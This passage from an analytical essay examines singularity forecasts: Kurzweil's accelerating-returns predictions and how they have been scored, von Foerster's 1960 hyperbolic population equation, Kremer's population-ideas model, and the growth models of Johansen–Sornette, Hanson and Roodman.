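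The same data fit Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI better. If the lower estimate of the brain's computing power is right, $1,000 bought one brain's worth of computing in 2023, about three years later than he predicted.

### The S-curve objection

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that a logistic curve describes real growth better. He argues that a quantity at the "knee" of such a curve, where growth seems about to explode, will grow only about a hundredfold more. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, but going from one brain to all human brains takes 33. Since the knee has no fixed position, Modis's factor is only a rough guide. The physicist Paul Davies also wrote in a review for *Nature* that exponential growth never lasts.

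Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one nears its limit, engineers and investors have a strong reason to develop another, so the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He counts four such transitions in computing before 2001. He also accepts that physics sets a final limit. In 2001 he thought computing would not approach that limit this century, but in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) he expected computing to reach it late in the century. He and Modis agree that growth must eventually level off, but disagree about how much is still to come.

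Past shifts from one computing technology to the next don't guarantee another. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips, and thought carbon nanotubes were a promising material for them. Manufacturers began stacking memory chips, but nanotubes had not replaced silicon by 2023. That year, a Google chip specialised for AI offered the best value for money in Kurzweil's data. Growth continued, but more slowly and mostly through new designs in silicon.

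Outside computing, the best support comes from communications. According to Kurzweil, the amount of information that a given band of radio spectrum can carry has doubled every 30 months since Marconi's transmissions of 1897. Engineers changed their methods many times in that period, which supports the idea that new technologies take over from exhausted ones. But a constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, so the example doesn't support the claim that the growth rate rises. Kurzweil also cites magnetic storage, which improved quickly for reasons largely separate from Moore's law, and genetic sequencing, whose cost he says halved every year from 1990.

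These are all ways of handling information. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that Kurzweil selected his examples and ignored the many technologies that don't follow the law. Passenger transport is an obvious case. Railways, cars, propeller planes and jets were each faster than what came before, but *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the fastest mode of transport has hardly become faster in the 70 years since jet airliners appeared. Nothing faster has replaced the jet, although people had plenty of reason to want it.

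Kurzweil responded to such cases by narrowing the law. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology", but by 2010 he wrote that it applied only to information technologies. When critics asked why razors, which had gone from one blade to four, did not have eight, he replied that shavers were "not (yet) an information technology". The narrower law is more plausible but harder to refute, because anyone can explain a technology's slow progress by saying that it has not yet become an information technology.

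The narrower law leads to a singularity only if information technology takes over everything else of importance. Medicine is Kurzweil's main example. He holds that it progressed linearly while it relied on accidental discoveries, and became an information technology once scientists had sequenced the genome. In 2005 he predicted that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s and make it possible to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. Neither happened in that decade, even though sequencing became much cheaper, so rapid improvement in an input does not guarantee equally rapid results.

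### The predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, so other people can check his record. He scored the 2009 list himself. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 correct (78 percent), 12 "essentially correct" (8 percent), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. The first two groups add up to 86 percent, a figure that other people often repeat, according to *Futurist predictions*.

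In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the same list into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from nine volunteers who worked with him directly, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent of ratings true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

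For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong collected 3,078 ratings of 105 statements from 34 volunteers. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports the result as 24 percent true and 67 percent false. The raters all agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second, which was less obvious, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

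| Assessment | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil counted predictions that came true late as "essentially correct", but this explains only a small part of the gap between his score for 2009 and the volunteers'. Without that group his score is still 78 percent, far above their 42 percent. Most of the difference must come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil had written, for instance, that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He had also predicted that most portable computers would lack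 keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. Someone who takes "embedded in clothing" to mean sewn into a jacket, and "portable computer" to mean a laptop, will mark both predictions wrong.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* shows how much the accuracy of a prediction can depend on its interpretation. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that computers would disappear by 2010. If a smartphone in a pocket counts as a computer that has disappeared, the prediction had already come true when he made it, but otherwise it failed.

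The score also depends on how the predictions are counted. When several statements depend on one technology, its failure can count as one miss or several, depending on how the scorer divides the text. Some statements are also much easier to get right than others. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the first half false and the second half true gave him 50 percent for a forecast that had missed its main point. Some volunteers may not have known which products were on sale, and the 12-point gap between the two groups shows how much the result depends on who does the scoring.

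These percentages do not show how Kurzweil compares with other forecasters. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance because many of the predictions were specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. A fair comparison would need other people's forecasts from 1999 on the same questions.

According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so he often predicted the right developments but expected them too early. If he is always about ten years early, his date for the singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If events take twice as long as he expects, counting from 2005, it moves to 2085. The results for 2009 and 2019 are not enough to decide between these two patterns.

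### The forecast since 2024

Kurzweil has not changed his predicted dates. According to its publisher, Penguin, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent in the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI, making themselves a million times more intelligent. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the merger of humans with AI by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

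Kurzweil still predicts the Singularity for 2045, but his reasoning has changed. In his 2005 book, he tied the date to a specific amount of computing. *Halfway to the Singularity* observes that the sequel still stresses the falling price of computing but makes no numerical predictions about it. The main event is now a brain-computer link with millions of channels. Whether people have such a link in 2045 depends at least as much on surgery, materials and regulation, which the old curve does not measure, as on the price of computing.

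*‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports another of Kurzweil's forecasts, that by 2032 science will add at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives, a point known as longevity escape velocity. Scientists interviewed about the forecast were interested but far from convinced.

The forecast for 2029 has a firmer test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under detailed rules they negotiated. The test requires a judge to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that if a machine passed in 2033 he would lose the bet, but his vision would still be "essentially correct".

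### Algorithms as well as hardware

AI did not advance by copying the brain region by region, the route that Kurzweil expected engineers to take and thought most promising. But in the 2001 essay he also described training large neural networks on written documents. He predicted that computers would be able to read and understand text by the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature. That training method is closer to how developers built the language models of the 2020s. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, his predicted date will have been right, but partly for the wrong reason.

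Better algorithms also let a given computer do more. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computing 11 times cheaper. The two gains multiply, so together they would have made training to that standard about 480 times cheaper.

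Such figures depend on the chosen target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision (2022)* warns that estimates made this way can vary about tenfold. Early programs can reach an easy target with more computing power, so better algorithms seem to matter little, but no practical amount of computing power lets them reach a hard one, so almost all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many models and tests on one scale of ability instead of relying on a single target. It then compares each model's ability with the computing power used to train it, and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. This is faster than most earlier estimates but broadly in line with them.

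Evidence from inside an AI company supports the same conclusion. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI abilities. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic and can see training data that outsiders cannot. Most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total to train, less than public estimates had suggested. By Kurzweil's estimate, one brain would take about 320 years to perform that many calculations. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of progress to algorithms.

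Hardware still matters for finding better algorithms, and Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That fits Kurzweil's idea that each generation of tools helps to produce the next, but it weakens his method of predicting dates from the price of hardware. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, they would make up for a hundredfold shortfall in hardware in about two and a half years. This comparison is rough because the sixfold figure is for training a model, while Kurzweil's brain estimate is for running one.

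There is some evidence that progress in AI has sped up, as his law would predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models are a plausible example of a new method replacing an older one, this time in software, but one change over a few years cannot show that others will follow on schedule until 2045.

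## The population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get a date from his curves, but a hyperbola gives a date without one. The best-known example describes world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity in late 2026. The journal *Science* published the paper, whose full title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

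### The equation

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. This assumption leads to the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot cooperate play a nearly zero-sum game, in which one gains what another loses. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case all of humanity acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition might be better at avoiding hazards and improving living conditions, so the growth rate would rise with population.

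The authors therefore made the growth rate proportional to a power of N, the number of people:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N, and so N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here a₀ and k are constants, K combines the two, and t₀ is the time at which N becomes infinite. If k is 1, N follows the simple hyperbola C/(T − t).

The authors searched the literature for estimates of world population, discarded any that seemed to copy another, and kept 24, ranging from the time of Christ almost to 1960. The best fit gave these values:

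- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Because k is so close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The 24 estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. Applied to the past, the equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is plausible, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper pointed this out, and remarked that the assumption about communication loses some of its meaning in the distant past.

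### The choice of day and the authors' intentions

The fitted value, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November. Two decimal places narrow it to about four days, which include Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), called the exact day a joke. The estimate has an error of five and a half years either way, so the equation's population could become infinite on any of about 4,000 days between the spring of 2021 and the spring of 2032.

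Readers have disagreed about how seriously to take the paper. When it appeared, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described its equations as "earnest and scholarly". DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, still treats the date as a real but badly wrong prediction. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, calls the paper tongue-in-cheek. Luis Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, and thinks von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed equation cannot predict a system that adapts, and to persuade people to act on population growth. Rocha was responding to a 2026 article in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, which covered the equation's innovation, successes and eventual failure but, in Rocha's view, missed the joke.

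The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers but could not fully settle whether von Foerster was serious. According to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly dropped the act. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise in a hurry after learning that the letter was a joke. The archive also holds a letter from a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, who wrote that women had no real choice about how many children to bear. Von Foerster answered that he agreed and would use what little influence he had, which makes it likely that at least his concern about birth rates was sincere.

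The paper's wording supports a reading between the two extremes. Its subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The paper ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, and a calculation that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. The authors' 1962 reply to their critics was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", according to Umpleby's list of the debate in *Papers on World Population*. A projection works out what would follow if a trend continued, without assuming that it will.

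The paper's one real forecast was its confident claim that technology would keep up with the need for food for at least three more generations. DeGeurin accepts that technology has mostly done so.

### When the world left the curve

In mid-1960, t₀ was 66.37 years away, so the equation gives 1.79 × 10¹¹/66.37^0.99, or 2.81 billion people. The table compares the equation's results with estimates of the actual population. The estimates for 1960 to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which took them mainly from United Nations yearbooks. The later estimates are current UN figures.

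| Middle of | Equation (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Equation's yearly growth until the next row | Actual yearly growth until the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | | |

For about three decades there were more people than the equation predicted. Umpleby titled his 1987 contribution to the debate "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The predicted population overtook the actual one in the early 1990s. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says it held until the 1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday,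 Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still above the prediction in 1994. The difference is trivial, since the predicted and actual populations were then so close that a slightly different estimate could reverse their order.

The growth rates had diverged much earlier. Population grew faster than the equation predicted in the 1960s and was about 12 percent ahead by 1970. Actual growth then slowed while the equation's growth kept accelerating, and the curve took another two decades to catch up. In 1990 the equation was within 5 percent of the real population, closer than in 1960, but it predicted more than twice the growth that followed. Judged only by the population total, the equation still seemed to work well about fifteen years after it had stopped describing how the population grew.

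The lengths of successive doublings show the same change. Based on figures in Hart's *News just in* (2026), the population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion and 48 to reach 4 billion in 1974. On a hyperbola, the next doubling should have taken about half as long as the last, but it took another 48 years, until 2022. Shendruk calculated that the equation implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

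### Other curves through the same history

The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the data, from 10,000 BCE to 2023, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He plotted 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity, so he didn't have to guess the date in advance. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up gradually, on a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper hyperbola with a singularity in 2030, but after 2000 the data departed from that curve too.

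Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. If Yakovenko is right about the switch, they were wrong, because the curve for the years before 1700 would have led her to a date eleven centuries too late. But it is uncertain whether there was a switch. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full data, but did find one after leaving out the years since 1960.

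Yakovenko attributes the switch to fossil fuels because the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. That is plausible, but better technology could instead have driven both increases.

Since population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaced the last hyperbola with a formula that stays finite:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

With C at 263 billion, the formula fits the data well from 1700 to 2023. It peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. This symmetry comes from the choice of formula, and no data support it yet. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s, which Hart puts at 10.3 billion. The UN figure that DeGeurin quotes for 2026, about 8.3 billion, is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

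Other fits give different dates. Yakovenko describes earlier work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried fits in which the population becomes infinite in 2030, 2040 or 2050. They needed only small changes in the exponent, from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14, to fit each date.

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, used an equation in which the growth rate depends exponentially on population. Von Foerster's formula is one approximation to it. The key constant, K (not the K above), is positive when a larger population speeds up growth and negative when it slows growth. On the trend before 1970, the equation's population could have become infinite as early as 2053. Around 1970 K changed from 0.072 to −0.032, and the equation no longer led to an infinite population. The equation can fit every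 period of history if K is allowed to change, but it does not predict when K will change, which is what forecasters most need to know.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered only a loose argument for why growth should speed up with numbers. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism, and it runs through technology. Suppose that output depends on the level of technology A and the number of people N, with a fixed amount of land:

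output = A × N^α, and so income per person = A × N^(α − 1)

where α is less than 1. If α is two-thirds, doubling the number of people on the same land cuts income per person by about a fifth.

Kremer's simplest model adds two assumptions. One comes from the economist Thomas Malthus: whenever income rises above a certain level, population grows until income is back where it was. Better technology then produces more people, not richer ones. With α at two-thirds, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An idea costs the same to discover whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everybody can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then gN, where g measures how inventive each person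 is. Together these give

(dN/dt)/N = [g/(1 − α)] × N

In the equation, the percentage growth rate of the population is proportional to the population itself, which makes growth hyperbolic. More people produce more ideas that make it possible to feed more people, so each doubling of the population takes less time than the last.

The loop can continue even if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, its relative effect keeps shrinking, and the growth rate in Kremer's model rises with the two-thirds power of population. This increase is slower than under a fixed percentage, but the growing number of inventors makes up for each invention's shrinking effect, so N still reaches infinity at a finite date. Vinge's feedback argument and Kurzweil's double exponential are more fragile because they require progress to outpace the growing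 difficulty of finding ideas.

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and a growth rate proportional to population accounted for 92 percent of the variation. A hyperbola with that slope has a constant C of about 191 billion, close to the 179 billion of the 1960 paper. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both studies used estimates of the same history, and those for early periods are partly guesswork. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but these rely on much of the same limited evidence.

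Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the order of the regions' land areas. Kremer calculated that the five regions had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order at random.

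That calculation treats every order as equally likely, although the regions also differed in climate, soil and other ways. The model predicts the regions' ranking better than their population densities. When Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of 0.36. The comparison between regions is still useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve through time, and the ranking is hard to explain if technology advances at a pace unrelated to population.

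### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's simplest model would also reach infinity, so he relaxed the Malthusian assumption by letting population take time to respond to better technology. While technology improves slowly, population can keep pace and income per person hardly rises. As the loop speeds up, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and income per person begins to climb.

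Higher income at first lets more children survive, but beyond some level parents choose to have fewer. Kremer suggests this may be because higher wages make time spent raising children more costly, women's earnings rise relative to men's, or people get more education. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. In this model, acceleration ends without famine or a shortage of space, because it has made people richer.

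Hart reports that the birth rate has fallen from 32 per 1,000 people in 1960, when women had about five children each, to 16 now, with 2.2 children per woman. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for the birth rate to be halved, and this happened without a worldwide "peoplo-stat". Cohen's criticism is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

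Kremer wrote after growth had begun to slow, so his model explains the break but did not predict it. Even then the evidence was ambiguous, and one standard test on his data found little sign of a break in 1970 because only two of the periods came after it. The strongest reason to think the slowdown would last was that rising income had caused it. Earlier drops below the trend had come from wars and epidemics, which were temporary shocks, and growth had recovered each time.

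### Could AI restore it?

People still produce ideas, but those ideas no longer lead to more people. For most of history, a society with better technology fed more children, and some of them grew up to be inventors. A rich society now buys machines instead of raising more children. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything, so greater wealth no longer brings a matching increase in inventors. Sending more people to university makes up for this only to a point.

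This weakens any prediction of a singularity that simply extends the acceleration of the past few thousand years. If population growth drove that acceleration, it stopped doing so in the decades after 1960, and a forecaster has to say what will drive it instead.

AI might be the replacement. If computers can do research, money can buy researchers again, much faster than families and schools can raise them. Their discoveries would increase output, and the extra output would pay for more computers. The computers would need to do a researcher's job and be cheap enough for their numbers to grow with the economy, but they would not need to be more intelligent than people.

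This produces another hyperbola only if the new loop is strong enough. Suppose output rises in proportion to technology, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to output. A 1 percent improvement in technology then pays for 1 percent more researchers, whereas in Kremer's example it fed 3 percent more people. If each idea again adds only a fixed amount to technology, the old loop still reaches infinity in finite time, but the new one produces ordinary exponential growth. The new loop would be stronger if better technology also made computers cheaper, since the same money would buy more researchers. If the price of computing halved whenever technology doubled, the number of AI researchers would rise with the square of technology, and the hyperbola would return.

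All of this assumes that AI can do every part of the work, which OpenAI's agents could not yet do in October 2026. As long as some part of research needs people, their number limits how fast the loop can run, and that number no longer grows with the economy.

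## World economic output and predictions of explosive growth

World population stopped growing hyperbolically when richer people began to have fewer children. Economic output could in principle have kept accelerating, because each person can produce more, so several researchers looked for a finite-time singularity in output. They usually measure output by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation.

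### Where the early figures come from

Measured figures for world output go back no more than a century or two. For earlier times, researchers multiply an estimate of population by a guess at income per person. Roodman's series in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) begins in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people each living on $400 a year in 1990 prices, which was the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. That gives a gross world product of $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019.

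The economic historian Brad De Long compiled a series of world economic output that other forecasters used. He let income per person vary a little, inferring it from the rate of population growth. Even so, his output estimates before about 1800 mostly reflect population size. Fitting the same curve to both output and population is therefore only weak confirmation, because the two series differ much only in the last two centuries.

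The early amounts are also tiny. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that, by De Long's estimates, output grew by less than $10 billion a century even during the rapid expansion after the spread of iron. The modern world adds that much about every three days. But on a logarithmic scale, a doubling in prehistory counts for as much as a doubling since 2000, so the early estimates, which are the least reliable, strongly influence the shape of the curve.

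The same paper gives a reason to expect output to accelerate more steeply than population. If income per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population, the total surplus rises with the square of population. When population follows C/(T − t), the surplus then follows 1/(T − t)², and both go to infinity at date T.

### A singularity around 2052

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. They found that curves with the singularity fixed at 2040, 2050 and 2060 all fitted De Long's economic output figures from the year 0 to 1998 satisfactorily. They did not use these figures to find the 2052 date.

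They also plotted the logarithm of output to reduce the effect of inflation, so in their curve the logarithm itself goes to infinity. Using the logarithm makes the curve's shape depend on the unit. Ten trillion dollars has a base-10 logarithm of 13 if counted in dollars but 1 if counted in trillions. Switching to trillions subtracts 12 from every point, so a simple power law that fits output in dollars will not fit the same output in trillions.

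The date came from population. A plain power law put the singularity in 2078. To narrow the estimate, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations:

p = A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]

where p is population and t_c the date of the singularity. The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so the swings speed up as t_c approaches. In the best fit each cycle lasts about 1/2.7 as long as the one before. A peak 1,000 years before the singularity would lead to others about 370, 136 and 50 years before it.

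The oscillations cut the typical error to about a quarter and moved the date to 2056. But the formula has seven adjustable numbers, the main series had only 18 population estimates, and a second solution put the singularity in 2079. Johansen and Sornette tested the result by adding and removing data. These are their dates when the series, always starting in the year 0, stops at different points:

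| Last year of data | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| 1999 | 2062 |

They set aside the result for 1970 as a poor match. The other four, together with three series that started later, gave dates from 2043 to 2062, which is where "2052 give or take ten years" comes from. That range is only the spread of the refitted dates and has no probability attached. A worse problem, also visible in the table, is that almost thirty years of additional data moved the predicted singularity 28 years later, so the date receded nearly as fast as time passed.

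Johansen and Sornette found some support in the stock market. A related formula, fitted to the Dow Jones index since 1790, put the singularity in 2053. A fit for 2046 was almost exactly as good, with a typical error of 0.23584 against 0.23582, and three other acceptable fits gave 2067, 2009 and 2007. The best-fitting curve put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, although Johansen and Sornette warned against trusting it close to the singularity. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024 and would have had to rise another 150 percent to reach 100,000 in 2026.

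They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that friction and limited size keep any real system from reaching infinity, so the slowdown was a sign that the change to a new regime had begun. This makes the theory hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth would count in its favour.

### Growth in separate eras

The economist Robin Hanson dropped the single curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, mostly De Long's, with newer population figures for the earliest dates. The simplest version of the model adds up several exponentials:

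Y = a₁e^(r₁t) + a₂e^(r₂t) + …

A large but slow-growing term dominates at first, until a faster-growing one overtakes it. With four terms, the average error was 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola had an error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004.

One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, did not match any obvious era. Hanson preferred a version that combines two terms x and y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). A large value of a makes the faster term take over suddenly, and a value near zero makes the change gradual. Three eras were then enough:

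| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The world economy grew about 246 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and about 144 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. If another era speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

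The start of that era is much less certain. If industry brings as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also compared industry with the long growth of animal brains before humans, which gives 2072 or 2120. All these dates depend on two or three past transitions. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson repeated the forecast with a doubling time of a month or less, and conceded that data on the early eras are poor.

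Hanson tested the model on a period outside the data used to fit it. Using data up to 1900, the four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version did worse, predicting a 22-fold rise. It also implied that the economy should by now be well on its way to doubling every 6.3 years, or growing nearly 12 percent a year, but by Roodman's figures, GWP took 19 years to double after 2000.

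A model with jumps can still lead to a singularity. If every era were about 150 times faster than the last and lasted nine doublings, the next one would last about 21 weeks and the one after that about a day. The infinite series of eras would finish within half a year of the first transition. Hanson expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades.

### A distribution of dates around 2047

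David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went back to a single curve and added chance. On logarithmic scales for both output and the time remaining, GWP since 10,000 BCE lies close to a straight line that ends in 2047. The values Roodman gives for that line correspond to

GWP = $30.7 quadrillion/(2047 − t)^1.79

The formula gives a gross world product (GWP) of $1.5 billion for 10,000 BCE and $79 trillion for 2019. Both figures are within 8 percent of the estimates, even though output rose 46,000-fold between those years. The exponent, 1.79, is slightly below the 2 obtained by squaring a population hyperbola. The annual growth rate in year t is 1.79/(2047 − t), so it rises roughly as GWP to the power of 0.56.

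A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects last because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman therefore added random shocks that feed into later growth, fitted the model to the data and ran 10,000 simulations. When they started from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output reached infinity was 1527, but among the first twenty runs, one got there by 3000 BCE and others had not by 5000 CE. When they started from the actual GWP of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way.

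In this model, the chance that the economy never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. The number is so extreme because the calculation allows for random events and errors in the fitted values, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking where the next figure fell in the simulated range. If the model were correct, these positions would be spread evenly across the range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. The equation underestimated the industrial revolution and overestimated recent growth. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) calculates that a surge as unexpected as the nineteenth century's would occur by chance about one time in ten.

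The case for the equation also rests on economic theory. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6 and output rises to 36. One generation later, output is 1,764. Standard models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes, which Roodman finds implausible.

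But labour in this example also grows with output, and falling birth rates have broken that link. In another version, Roodman let the economy use up natural resources, and output collapsed instead of exploding. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might spike or plunge.

### Can the data tell acceleration from jumps?

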